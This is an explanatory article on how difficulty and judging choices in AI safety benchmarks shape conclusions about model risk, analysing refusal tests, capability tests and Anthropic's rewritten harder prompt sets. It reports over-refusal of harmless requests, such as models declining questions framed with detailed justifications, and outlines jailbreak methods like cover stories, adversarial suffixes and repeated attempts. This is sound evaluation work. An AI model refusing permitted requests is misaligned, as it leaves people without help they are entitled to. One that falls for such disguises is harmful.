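# How difficulty levels in AI safety benchmarks shape conclusions about model risk

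## What safety benchmarks measure and why their difficulty matters

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts or tasks, with a rule for scoring how an artificial intelligence (AI) model responds. Companies run safety benchmarks before they release a model, and outside researchers run them to compare models from different companies. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The prompts and tasks vary widely in difficulty. Almost every current model refuses a direct request for help with a bomb, but some still comply when the request hides the same aim inside a long, plausible story. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on one benchmark and poorly on another, and someone who sees only one of the results may badly misjudge how much risk the model poses.

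### Items, judges and pass rates

Each prompt or task in a benchmark is an *item*. The model responds to the item, and a *judge* decides whether the response passes. The judge can be a person, but is more often a program or a second language model. The *pass rate* is the share of items a model passes, and evaluators usually compare two models by their pass rates on the same items.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for something nobody can measure directly, such as harmlessness. On this view, the items are a sample from a much larger set the builders could have used, so what a score can mean depends largely on how they chose the sample. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling from a defined range of tasks. Only 16% came with uncertainty estimates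 or statistical tests for comparing results, so readers of the rest have to guess whether a gap of a point or two is due to chance.

Whether a response passes a safety benchmark depends on the judge that grades it. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, using the judge that each benchmark's builders prescribed. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, uses a program that looks for fixed strings of text, while HarmBench, another widely used set, uses a language model. The judge's strictness also matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a case in which the model declined to name the injection dose that a user wanted and then explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades conservatively, and its evaluation flagged many responses of this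 sort for their procedural detail, even where the model was discouraging drug use. A more lenient judge would have passed more of these responses, making the model appear safer.

The choice of items can change a score even more. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined four datasets from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford, that plausibly test whether models refuse harmful requests. Three had mean pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94. They were saturated, meaning that nearly every model passed nearly every item and the scores no longer separated the models. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 0.67. Of its 400 items, 100 ask for copyrighted text, and Stewart and colleagues argue that success on those depends mostly on what a model memorised in training. A low pass rate may therefore reflect harder items or items that test something else.

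### Tests of behaviour and tests of dangerous capability

A *behaviour test* measures what a model tends to do. The most familiar kind presents harmful requests, and the model passes by refusing them. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so developers also test for *over-refusal*, which is refusing a harmless request, such as a programmer asking how to kill a frozen process. The model passes an over-refusal test by answering. Truthfulness tests are also behaviour tests, and the model passes them by giving true answers.

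Scores on the first two kinds tend to move in opposite directions. Across the models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied, those that did better at refusing harmful requests on HarmBench and a similar benchmark, SORRY-Bench, tended to do worse on an over-refusal benchmark, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A model's average over all the tests can therefore rise because it has become more likely to refuse any request. Developers can overcome this tendency. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while also being more helpful on legitimate ones.

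Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 illustrate the behaviour scores seen at leading companies. The company tested single requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through the programming interface, with no standing instructions from an operator, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. On the consumer site claude.ai, where Anthropic's own instructions precede every conversation, Fable 5.1 scored higher, at 99.53% compared with 98.54% for Opus 5. Both models refused less than 0.5% of harmless requests in both settings. Which model refuses harmful requests more reliably therefore depends on the setting, even before considering how difficult the test items are.

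A *dangerous-capability test* measures whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer or helping someone produce a weapon. It does not measure whether the model would agree to do so for an ordinary user, and testers often remove safeguards so that refusals do not hide the ability. For example, OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks from known software flaws, and Astra scored 100%. A perfect score would be the best possible result on a refusal test, but here it meant that Astra could carry out everything the test required of an attacker. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a newer set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. On these too, Astra succeeded far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

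How a test result bears on risk depends on both the item's difficulty and whether it tests refusal or attack ability. A model that fails a hard refusal item has helped with something harmful because someone asked cleverly enough, which is bad news. A model that fails a hard attack task has reached a limit on the damage it could do, which is reassuring if the testers gave it a fair chance and it performed at its full ability. Failing an easy refusal item is alarming because anyone could have typed that request. Passing an easy attack task is little evidence of danger, since many people could manage the task without help.

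### Why a pass rate is not yet a statement about risk

Risk, in its simplest form, is how often a harm occurs in use, weighted by its severity. A pass rate reflects how often a model fails on the items chosen for a benchmark, and it normally counts every failure equally, so it measures neither how often harm occurs in use nor how severe that harm is.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% used a pass-or-fail proportion as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity. As a first step towards measuring risk, they propose multiplying a model's failure rate in a category of request by how common that category is in real conversations. They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, a small and now old model, using frequencies from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.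 The model refused 97.8% of the benchmark's self-harm requests, and self-harm made up 0.05% of real queries, which gives about one failure per 100,000 queries. It refused 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which made up 5.93% of real queries, so the same formula gives about nine failures per 1,000. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula.) The model's failure rate on the benchmark was about seven times as high for sexual content as for self-harm, but its estimated rate of failures in real use was about 800 times as high.

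That calculation assumes that real messages in a category are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's items. The estimate is too high if the benchmark's builders chose especially difficult prompts, and too low if users are craftier than the builders were. The calculation also leaves out severity, and one bad answer about self-harm may matter more than many explicit stories.

The risk a model poses across a population also depends on how many people use it. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on conversations about suicide attempts among American teenagers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times greater for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of that difference comes from the assumed platform shares, 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol's developer and 3% for Claude Sonnet 5's. These are rough estimates of exposure, and the study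 did not observe actual harm. A parent choosing a chatbot needs something close to the 12.5% rate, while an official assessing risk across a country also needs to know how many people use each model.

### Two models and two sets of items

In a hypothetical example, two models are tested on an easy set and a hard set of harmful requests. On the easy set, model A passes 99% of the items and model B passes 98%. On the hard set, model A passes 60% and model B passes 80%. Which model looks safer depends on the difficulty of the set.

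A plain average of the two sets assumes that half of the harmful requests a model receives will be hard. On that assumption, A scores 79.5% and B scores 89%, and someone comparing these averages will probably conclude that B is safer. Assuming a different share of hard requests would give different results.

| Share of harmful requests that are like the hard set | A fails | B fails |
|---|---|---|
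| 1% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 8.8% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 20.5% | 11.0% |

If *h* is the share of harmful requests that are hard, A fails on a proportion 0.01 + 0.39*h* of harmful requests and B on 0.02 + 0.18*h*. A fails less often than B when *h* is below 1/21, or a little under 5%, and more often when *h* is above it. If a failure on a hard request does ten times as much harm as a failure on an easy one, perhaps because people who write elaborate requests tend to have more serious aims, B becomes the safer model once about one harmful request in 200 is hard.

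So the answer depends on which requests the model will receive, and no benchmark score contains that information. A homework helper for schools will receive a different mix of requests than a general-purpose model open to anyone through an API. The mix can also change in response to the model, since people often rephrase and try again after a refusal.

With 200 items in each set, A fails two easy items and B fails four, a difference that chance could easily produce. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap on the hard set, where A fails 80 items and B fails 40. Hard items are useful for distinguishing models, which is a large part of why benchmark builders want them. But where hard requests are rare, the case for preferring A rests entirely on the easy set, where the evidence of a difference is weakest. If the two models are equally good on easy requests, B is the safer choice for any mix that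 includes hard ones.

If the same percentages came from a dangerous-capability test, with easy and hard hacking tasks in place of harmful requests, B would be the more worrying model. Its 80% on the hard tasks would mean it could carry out attacks that A could not.

### What rests on these scores

Companies use test results to decide whether and how to release a model. OpenAI, for instance, now requires certain behaviour tests before it makes Astra-class models widely available as coding agents, even to its own staff, and a bad result can block that deployment.

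Developers rely heavily on capability findings when they choose safeguards. OpenAI strengthened its protections after judging that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, roughly the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it fell short of a higher threshold, replacing the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It kept the biological safeguards from the previous model, Fable 5. The reassurance in this case came from the model's failure to meet the harder standard, a judgment that Anthropic says it holds with some uncertainty.

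Safeguards can restrict legitimate users as well as protect the public, so a test that errs in either direction does harm. Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it would send queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model, that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and that it would sometimes catch harmless requests. A test that overstates a model's capability leads to such restrictions when they aren't needed, while one that understates it leaves out protections the public needs.

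Companies also cite these scores when they tell the public about progress. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor. The system card describes the kind of test behind such claims. OpenAI built its main set of challenging prompts around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and it warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. The claim may well be correct for requests of that kind, but it does not establish how much safer Astra is for the average user. Comparing Astra with a rival's model is harder still because organisations use different judges, test procedures and limits on how many attempts an attacker gets, as Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out in *EvalSafetyGap*.

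All of these decisions depend on how hard builders choose to make the items, and they have three main ways to choose. They can write some items to be easier and others to be harder. They can test candidate items on one or more chosen models and keep only those that the models fail, which is called adversarial filtering. Or they can collect many models' answers and estimate each item's difficulty from the pattern of passes and failures, using a family of statistical models called item response theory. An item that counts as hard by one of these methods can count as easy by another.

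## What it means for a safety test item to be difficult

Methods of rating difficulty can disagree because "difficult" has at least four meanings. An item may be difficult for people, difficult by design, difficult for a particular set of AI models, or difficult according to a statistical model fitted to many AI models' answers. A "hard" tier therefore means little until its builders explain which meaning they intended.

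### Four notions of difficulty

*Difficulty for people* is the time or expertise a person needs to complete an item correctly. It suits dangerous-capability tests, and builders of hacking tests often use the time a skilled person takes. It suits refusal tests less well, because anyone can refuse and the only hard part is working out whether the request is harmful. A chemist may see at once that a question about an obscure compound is really about a weapon, while most people would miss it.

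*Difficulty by construction* comes from a feature that the author adds to an item, expecting it to make models fail. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that accept images as well as text, grades each item's text by how well it hides the user's intent. At the low level, the text asks for the harmful thing outright. At the medium level, euphemisms replace the explicit words. At the high level, the text is harmful only when combined with the image. Anthropic similarly rewrites test prompts to make harder versions of them. An author can assign such levels before testing any model on the item, but they are only predictions, and an elaborate disguise may not make any model fail.

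An item's *difficulty for a set of models* is the share of those models that fail it, or *k/m* if *k* of *m* models fail. A dataset's difficulty is the average difficulty of its items.

The measured difficulty of a safety test depends heavily on which models take it. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that uses one language model to write test questions that other models will fail. Ten models of the time complied with 38% of the harmful requests in its safety dataset, on average. The average was 11% for the two Claude models and 73% for the two Mistral models. For tests of knowledge and mathematics, the paper defines difficulty as the error rate of the best model. By that definition, the safety dataset's difficulty would be 11% rather than 38%.

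A test item's difficulty also depends on how responses are scored. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) collected responses from 13 open-source models to the prompts of five safety benchmarks, then graded every response with all five benchmarks' scoring methods. ForbiddenQuestions' scorer rated 97% of the responses to its own prompts unsafe, while JailbreakBench's scorer rated about 12% of those same responses unsafe. The first scorer flags almost anything that looks like an answer, while the second checks for specific harmful details. Answering these prompts safely therefore appears nearly impossible for the models under the first scorer and fairly easy under the second.

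*Fitted difficulty* is the number that item response theory assigns to an item, alongside an estimate of each model's ability. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prefer it to a plain failure rate because they think difficulty should reflect how capable the failing models were as well as how many failed. Both measures are calculated from results, so adding or removing models can change them.

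### Severity

The *severity* of an item is how much harm would follow if the model complied. Shi and colleagues score it from 0 to 10, where 7 and above means lethal or catastrophic, and they score it separately from how well the wording disguises the intent. When they reword a request to disguise it, they keep the original severity score because the user still wants the same thing. Rewording a request for help with a poisoning can therefore move it from the easiest level to the hardest without changing its severity.

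That rule makes sense for requests but less so for answers, since a model may respond to a euphemism with something too vague to be useful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes a training method that rewards safe and helpful answers instead of flat refusals. The researchers graded the answers directly and found that models trained this way gave unsafe answers less often. The unsafe answers they did give also tended to be less severe, an improvement that a failure rate doesn't measure.

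AutoBencher provides some evidence against the common assumption that the hard tier of a safety benchmark contains the most dangerous requests. The system proposes harmful topics, writes requests about them, tries these on a target model and uses the results to choose more promising topics. Li and colleagues ran it once against Claude models, which were better at refusing, and once against GPT and Mistral models, which were worse. They call the resulting safety datasets "hard" and "easy" respectively. The labels fitted the Claude models well, since these models scored almost perfectly on the easy set and most of the successful attacks on them came from the hard one.

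Crowd workers then rated how harmful it would be to comply with each request, from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely harmful). The median was 2.5 for the hard set and 3 for the easy set. The paper suggests that the stronger models' weaknesses involved subtler harms. For example, when asked how a film hero could disable a pursuer's car with a chemical reaction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested putting sugar or water in the fuel tank.

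This is weak evidence on its own. The gap is half a point, and the procedure guaranteed only two raters per prompt. The raters also read the requests in their disguised form, so a cover story that worked on the model may also have made the request seem milder to them.

Still, there is good reason to expect the pattern. Developers have the strongest incentive to train their models against the worst requests, and blatant ones are the easiest to recognise. As training removes failures on these requests, the remaining failures increasingly involve requests whose harm is mild, disputed or well hidden. A benchmark built from whatever strong models still fail will therefore contain many such requests.

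The results in Gondil (2026), *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, fit this explanation. Gondil gave 300 requests at five levels of harm to four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The models refused 0.3% of "borderline" requests and 57% of "likely harmful" ones. If a benchmark required refusal at both levels, the models would fail 99.7% of the borderline items and 43% of the likely harmful ones, so the less harmful items would be much harder.

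Difficulty and severity are more closely linked in dangerous-capability tests, because defeating strong defences usually gives an attacker more than defeating weak ones. The link is still loose, since a puzzle built around an obsolete program can be extremely hard to solve but useless to a criminal.

### Ambiguity about the right answer

Gondil's borderline requests also show how easily ambiguity can be mistaken for difficulty. If the builder decides that models should *answer* these requests, the failure rate falls from 99.7% to 0.3%, even though the requests and responses are the same. Informed people don't agree on the right answer to an ambiguous item, whereas a hard mathematics problem has a right answer that few people find.

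Experts do not always agree on how to rate a response. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to messages about mental health. Although the psychiatrists first trained together on the rating scales, their agreement on the eight qualities they rated ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, on a measure where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. They disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about responses concerning attention deficit disorder. In interviews, each described a coherent approach. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user, another cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and the third gave great weight to cultural context. More time or expertise would probably not have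 made them agree.

Ambiguity does not reliably predict which items are hard for models. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of how well language models mark short written answers, found no dependable link between how much human markers disagreed on a question and how badly models marked it. Marking short answers is very different from safety testing, but the finding is a reason not to use disagreement among raters as a stand-in for difficulty.

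Developers of safety benchmarks handle ambiguous items in different ways. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of these developers. One had used group discussions and several rounds of annotation to bring expert raters' labels closer together, while another thought safety was subjective and expected some disagreement. The paper also cites a review by Yu and colleagues, which found that developers often exclude borderline items. Excluding them makes scores easier to interpret, but the scores then provide little evidence of how a model handles contested requests, which may be common in real use.

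### The effort an attacker spends

An attacker's *effort* is the time, skill or computing power spent on getting a harmful answer. More effort usually raises the failure rate, so the two are easy to confuse. Li and Kaiyom's paper reports that HarmBench's plain requests succeeded 28% of the time on average. For the same harmful aims, the average was 45% when the attacker did more work by using GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of odd characters to add to a request. AutoBencher's requests, which use cover stories such as a security audit, succeeded 38% of the time, and a run of AutoBencher cost about $15.

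A high failure rate can come from a prompt that anyone might type or from one that took days of computing to find. These imply different risks, at least until someone posts the second prompt online and others can copy and paste it.

Effort can also mean repeated attempts. Suppose a model fails an item on 2% of attempts. A benchmark that tries the item once will nearly always record a pass, and the item will look easy. Someone who tries it 50 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, if the attempts are independent.

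### Do people and models find the same items hard?

Benchmark builders who sort items into tiers by human judgement usually hope that models will struggle with the same items as people. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, checked this for six tests of knowledge and reasoning. They took results from a public leaderboard, covering between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each test. From these results alone, without human judgement, they ranked each test's items by difficulty using the simplest form of item response theory, then divided the ranking into ten equal groups. Two newer models whose results weren't used in the ranking also did worse as the groups got harder, so the ranking applies to more than the models used to make it.

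The researchers compared this ranking with several measures of difficulty for people, including school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps and the length of the answer. Most of the correlations were weaker than 0.3, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings match. The two highest were 0.56, for answer length in a set of competition mathematics problems, and 0.49, for reasoning steps in a set of school word problems. Even these relationships did not hold across datasets. In the competition problems, for example, the correlation with reasoning steps was −0.08. Expert ratings and school grades had very little relation to difficulty for models.

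A question's school level can differ sharply from its difficulty group. One question for eight-year-olds asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It was in the hardest group, and three well-known models with up to 72 billion parameters all got it wrong. The same models correctly answered a college-level question about classifying a newly discovered enzyme, which was in the easiest group.

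Other studies have found somewhat better agreement, at least in mathematics. Kordi and colleagues' competition problems all came from the highest of five human-assigned levels, which left little variation for a human measure to explain. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) covers all five levels and reports that fitted difficulty generally rose from one to the next, with exceptions such as the lowest level of geometry. *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.34 between human ratings of mathematics problems and a fitted difficulty based on 35 models. Human labels seem somewhat informative about broad groups of mathematics problems, but they are a poor guide to any single item.

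None of these tests measures safety, so applying the result to refusal items is an extrapolation. I expect human labels to be no more accurate there, because whether a model refuses depends heavily on what its developer trained it to refuse, which a rater cannot tell from the prompt.

A difficulty tier based on human judgement is best treated as a prediction that models will fail its items more often. Benchmark builders can check this by running a varied group of models, and they should publish the failure rates next to the labels. If models do no worse on the "hard" tier, a good score there isn't evidence that a model copes with difficult requests. Asking a language model to assign the labels in place of people is unlikely to help. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that models' estimates of how hard exam questions were for students agreed with one another more than with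 the measured difficulty.

Human difficulty matters for another reason in dangerous-capability tests. If a task takes an expert several weeks, a model that can do it gives novices an ability they lacked. This is important for risk even if most other models can also do the task easily.

### Three hard cases

The distinctions matter most for items that the four notions classify differently. The table covers a blunt request for instructions to build a weapon of mass destruction, a mental health message that experts disagree about, and an item that only one family of models fails.

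| | Blunt catastrophic request | Disputed mental-health message | Item that one family fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for people | Very low: anyone can see the harm | High, and extra time may not help | Could be anything |
| Difficulty by construction | Lowest level: the intent is explicit | Depends on how indirect the author made it | Could be anything |
| Share of models that fail | Close to zero | Depends on whose standard the judge applies | Depends on how many of the family are in the set |
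| Fitted difficulty | Very low | Depends on the judge in the same way | One number describes it poorly |
| Severity | Extreme | Disputed, possibly high | Could be anything |

The blunt request belongs in the easiest tier by every notion of difficulty, yet failing it would be worse than failing almost any item in the hard tier. In a benchmark of 1,000 items, that failure would lower a model's score by only a tenth of a percentage point. Builders who drop easy items because nearly every model passes them could not detect it. If testers instead want to know whether the model *could* produce working instructions, the request becomes a dangerous-capability item, and a very hard one, because few people have the necessary expertise.

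Jafari and colleagues' data show how much the failure rate for the disputed message can vary with the rater's standard. The psychiatrists rated, among other qualities, how clear the chatbot was about its own limits. One psychiatrist gave 170 of the responses a 4 out of 5. Another, who wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, gave 163 of the same responses a 2. With a pass mark of 3, none of the 170 would fail by the first psychiatrist's standard, and at least 163 (about 96%) would fail by the second's. Averaging the two scores gives a 3, which reflects neither view. Reporting both failure rates and keeping such items out of the difficulty tiers would be more informative.

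An item that one model family fails can look easy or hard depending on which other models are tested. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) describes attacks on four models acting as agents with access to tools. Three never took a harmful action, while the attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded 48% of the time. The average success rate across the four is 12%, which matches none of the individual rates. Replacing two of the resistant models with models from GPT-4o mini's family that behaved the same way it did would raise the average to 36%.

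AutoBencher's results show the same dependence, since its dataset was harder than HarmBench mainly for the models it was built against. The system searched for weaknesses in five models, and all five refused its requests less often than they refused HarmBench's. Of the five other models tested, four refused AutoBencher's requests more often than HarmBench's. The exception was GPT-4o, which is closely related to two of the targeted models. Li and Kaiyom's paper similarly attributes the surprisingly good results of Meta's Llama models to the fact that the search hadn't targeted them.

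When only one model family fails an item, the cause may also be a deliberate choice by its developer. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compares how different companies' models respond to sensitive requests. Claude 4 Opus refused far more requests about biology than other models did, which the paper attributes to separate filters that Anthropic had added. On an over-refusal test, a harmless biology question might trigger those filters while every other model answered it. The failure would be real, but it would come from Anthropic's caution about biology, and the question might be easy.

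## Writing easier and harder versions of the same test

The most direct way to build easy and hard tiers is to write two or more versions of the same request, as Shi and colleagues did in MME-Safety. This method doesn't use any model's failures to choose the hard prompts, so the hard tier isn't biased against particular models. Adversarial filtering and OpenAI's challenging prompts can introduce that bias. But the author is still only predicting that the versions labeled "hard" will be harder.

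### Anthropic's rewritten prompts

Anthropic tried this on a large scale in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Its standard tests used 6,000 handwritten prompts, each a single message. Some were harmful requests and others were harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Recent models scored close to perfect on both. A commentary on the previous model, *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, had already called the harmful set "saturated" at 99.78% and argued that the real test was now how often a model refused harmless requests. Anthropic still used the standard sets to catch models getting worse, but near-perfect scores made it hard to notice other changes in behaviour or find areas for improvement.

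The company therefore generated new prompts automatically, 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless for each of 14 policy areas, or 140,000 in all. It left out a fifteenth area, high-yield explosives, which it had just added to the standard tests. It ran the new prompts only in English, whereas the standard tests covered seven languages.

Anthropic then rewrote the harmful requests to ask for the same practical help without wording that gave away the user's purpose. It added elaborate justifications and academic framing to the harmless requests. In one harmless example, the user originally asks how unconscious bias forms and how researchers measure it. In the rewritten version, the user first explains that they are a psychology student writing a thesis. Most people would find the question at least as innocent with this introduction, so the rewriting makes the item harder only for a model that treats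 the introduction as a possible cover story.

### The harder harmful requests were barely harder

The table shows how often four models responded harmlessly to harmful requests. The middle column includes only the English results from the standard test, for a fairer comparison with the harder set, which is entirely in English.

| Model | Standard set, seven languages | Standard set, English | Harder set, English |
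|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.64% | 99.11% | 99.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.69% | 99.48% | 99.28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.95% | 98.60% | 98.40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.70% | 99.00% | 98.62% |

Anthropic found only marginal differences between scores on the harder set and the seven-language scores, with a few more harmful requests getting through on the harder set. In English, three of the models did slightly worse on the harder set, by 0.20 to 0.38 points, and Opus 4.6 did slightly better. Anthropic labeled the set "higher-difficulty", but it mostly failed to make the harmful requests harder for the models to handle.

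One possible reason is that these models recognise a harmful aim even without the explicit words. Another is that the handwritten prompts were already fairly subtle, so the rewritten ones were no subtler. Anthropic could have distinguished these explanations by also reporting scores on the original automatically generated prompts, but it published only the scores on the rewritten versions.

The judge may also have missed some failures. When Anthropic replaced the model that graded its single-message tests in May 2026, it said the old judge tended to give extreme scores, so that judge may have passed some moderate violations as harmless. Vaguely worded requests seem especially likely to produce moderate violations, since a model may give partial help without recognizing the purpose. The harder set probably used the same judge as the standard one, and if so, its scores were probably somewhat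 too high. Anthropic retired the harder set when it changed the judge, so it did not report how models did on the rewritten requests under stricter grading.

Opus 4.5 scored 0.10 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the harder set, a gap of about 100 extra failures per 100,000 requests. Anthropic reported that the gap was statistically significant, particularly because of the large number of prompts, but its reviewers saw no meaningful difference in safety when they examined the responses. These findings are compatible because statistical significance means only that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, and with enough prompts even a tiny gap will be significant. With 6,000 prompts, each asked once, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.3 points, which is too large to detect a gap of 0.10.

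Even the statistical claim depends on the prompts being reasonably independent. Anthropic made several versions of each prompt, and a model that fails one version will often fail the others. If many of the 5,000 prompts in an area were variants of the same request, the uncertainty is larger than it would be for 5,000 independent prompts.

### The harder harmless requests separated the models

Rewriting the harmless requests had a much larger effect. This table shows how often the same models refused them, so lower figures are better.

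| Model | Standard set, seven languages | Standard set, English | Harder set, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.83% | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.09% | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.26% | 0.04% | 6.01% |

Sonnet 4.5 refused the fewest harmless requests on the standard set and the most on the harder one. The standard scores would have badly misled someone choosing a model for a university, where people routinely explain who they are and why they are asking.

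Anthropic attributes the difference to how the models treat detailed justifications. In one test, a user claiming to be a medical student described an upcoming presentation, the supervising doctor and the textbooks they had read, then asked which symptoms suggest chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 declined, citing the detailed setup as one reason for concern, while Opus 4.6 answered. Sonnet 4.5 refused 11.69% of the rewritten requests in its default mode and 5.32% when it reasoned at length, so the extra reasoning seems to have prevented some refusals.

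Some suspicion of elaborate justifications is reasonable, because attackers invent them too. A model could get a near-perfect score on these harmless requests either by ignoring the justification and judging the question itself, or by believing any justification it is given. Anthropic thinks that Opus 4.6 does the first. The scores can't confirm this, because Anthropic disguised the harmful requests by making them less explicit and did not report a separate test of harmful requests with elaborate justifications, on which a model that believes every justification would do badly.

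A test made only of harmless requests would not penalise a model for believing a user's framing too easily, and later results suggest that this gap matters. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5's failures in several policy areas were concentrated in requests presented as a mockup, fiction or roleplay. In a separate audit, it found that Claude Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

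### Why models sometimes do better on the harder tier

Opus 4.6 refused 0.68% of harmless requests on the standard set but only 0.04% on the harder one. This is an *inversion*, in which a model does better on the supposedly harder tier. Anthropic says this is probably because the harder set was only in English and left out explosives, a subject on which Opus 4.6 was unusually cautious.

Limiting the standard set to English lowers the refusal rate from 0.68% to 0.37%, as the English column above shows, which suggests that language accounts for about half of the gap. If explosives accounted for the rest and the 15 areas were equal in size, Opus 4.6 would have to refuse about 5% of harmless English questions about explosives. That is possible, but Anthropic published no figure for it, and the handwritten and generated prompts may also have differed in other ways.

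Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on the harder set of harmful requests (98.40%) than on the standard set (97.95%). Language is enough to explain this reversal, because the model scored 98.60% on the standard set in English, which is higher than its score on the harder set.

A mismatch between the sets can also hide a real effect. Opus 4.5 refused harmless requests nearly four times as often on the harder set, which adds elaborate justifications, as on the English part of the standard set (0.83% versus 0.22%). The overall rates don't show this difference because both were 0.83%.

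The largest inversion came two months later, in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests on the standard set and 99.14% on the harder one. Language cannot be the reason this time, since the model's English score on the standard set was even lower, at 97.64%. Anthropic had just added requests about illegal and controlled substances to the standard set but not to the harder one, and Mythos Preview responded inappropriately to more than 25% of them. The standard set in later cards covers 16 policy areas. If the areas are equal in size, a 25% failure rate in one of them lowers the overall score by about 1.6 points, more than the 1.3-point gap between the two sets.

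On the standard set, Mythos Preview scored 1.4 points below Opus 4.6, and Anthropic traced almost all of the difference to substances, a subject that had been added to that set. On the harder set of 14,000 disguised requests, the two models were practically tied, at 99.14% and 99.19%. Someone who trusted the harder set because of its name would have missed the regression.

### What Anthropic uses now

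Anthropic retired the harder sets in May 2026, in its card for Claude Opus 4.8, about three months after introducing them. It said that recent models had quickly reached or come close to the limit on both, and that the sets added little to the results from its smaller, original sets. The separation on harmless requests had vanished by April, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused only 0.16% of them, compared with 8.50% for Sonnet 4.5.

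Anthropic now prefers to have its policy experts keep revising the standard tests to reflect new threats and how people use its models. For the June 2026 card on Claude Fable 5, the experts updated the prompts about violence to put less weight on persuasive writing that supports violence and more on planning an attack. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its longer test conversations about tracking and surveillance. The cards for Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 report these standard tests without a separate harder tier.

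Much of the difficulty now comes from longer conversations. Anthropic (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on 600 single requests about elections and on a separate set of conversations in which a simulated user tried over several messages to get the model to break the rules. Haiku 5.5 refused 0.33% of the legitimate single requests and handled every harmful one safely. When accessed through the API, it behaved appropriately from start to finish in 99% of the conversations, compared with 93% for Haiku 4.5.

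Revising the standard tests has kept them informative. Opus 5 scored 96.34% on harmful requests, which leaves more room for models to differ than the 99% scores of early 2026. Anthropic could also identify where Opus 5 fell behind other recent models, mainly by giving too much practical detail about illegal substances and disordered eating. Disordered eating remains a weakness, as Claude Opus 5.5 responded harmlessly to 95.64% of risky requests on the topic, compared with 96.89% for Opus 5.

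There was still a case for keeping the harder harmless set, perhaps in a smaller version. Anthropic keeps its nearly saturated standard tests because they can catch a model that gets worse, and the harder set could have done the same. Shortly after the set's retirement, Sonnet 5 refused 1.54% of harmless requests on claude.ai, about three times as many as Fable 5 or Opus 5. A few thousand requests with elaborate justifications might have shown whether Sonnet 5 was treating long explanations as suspicious, as Sonnet 4.5 had.

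### Conditions for a fair split

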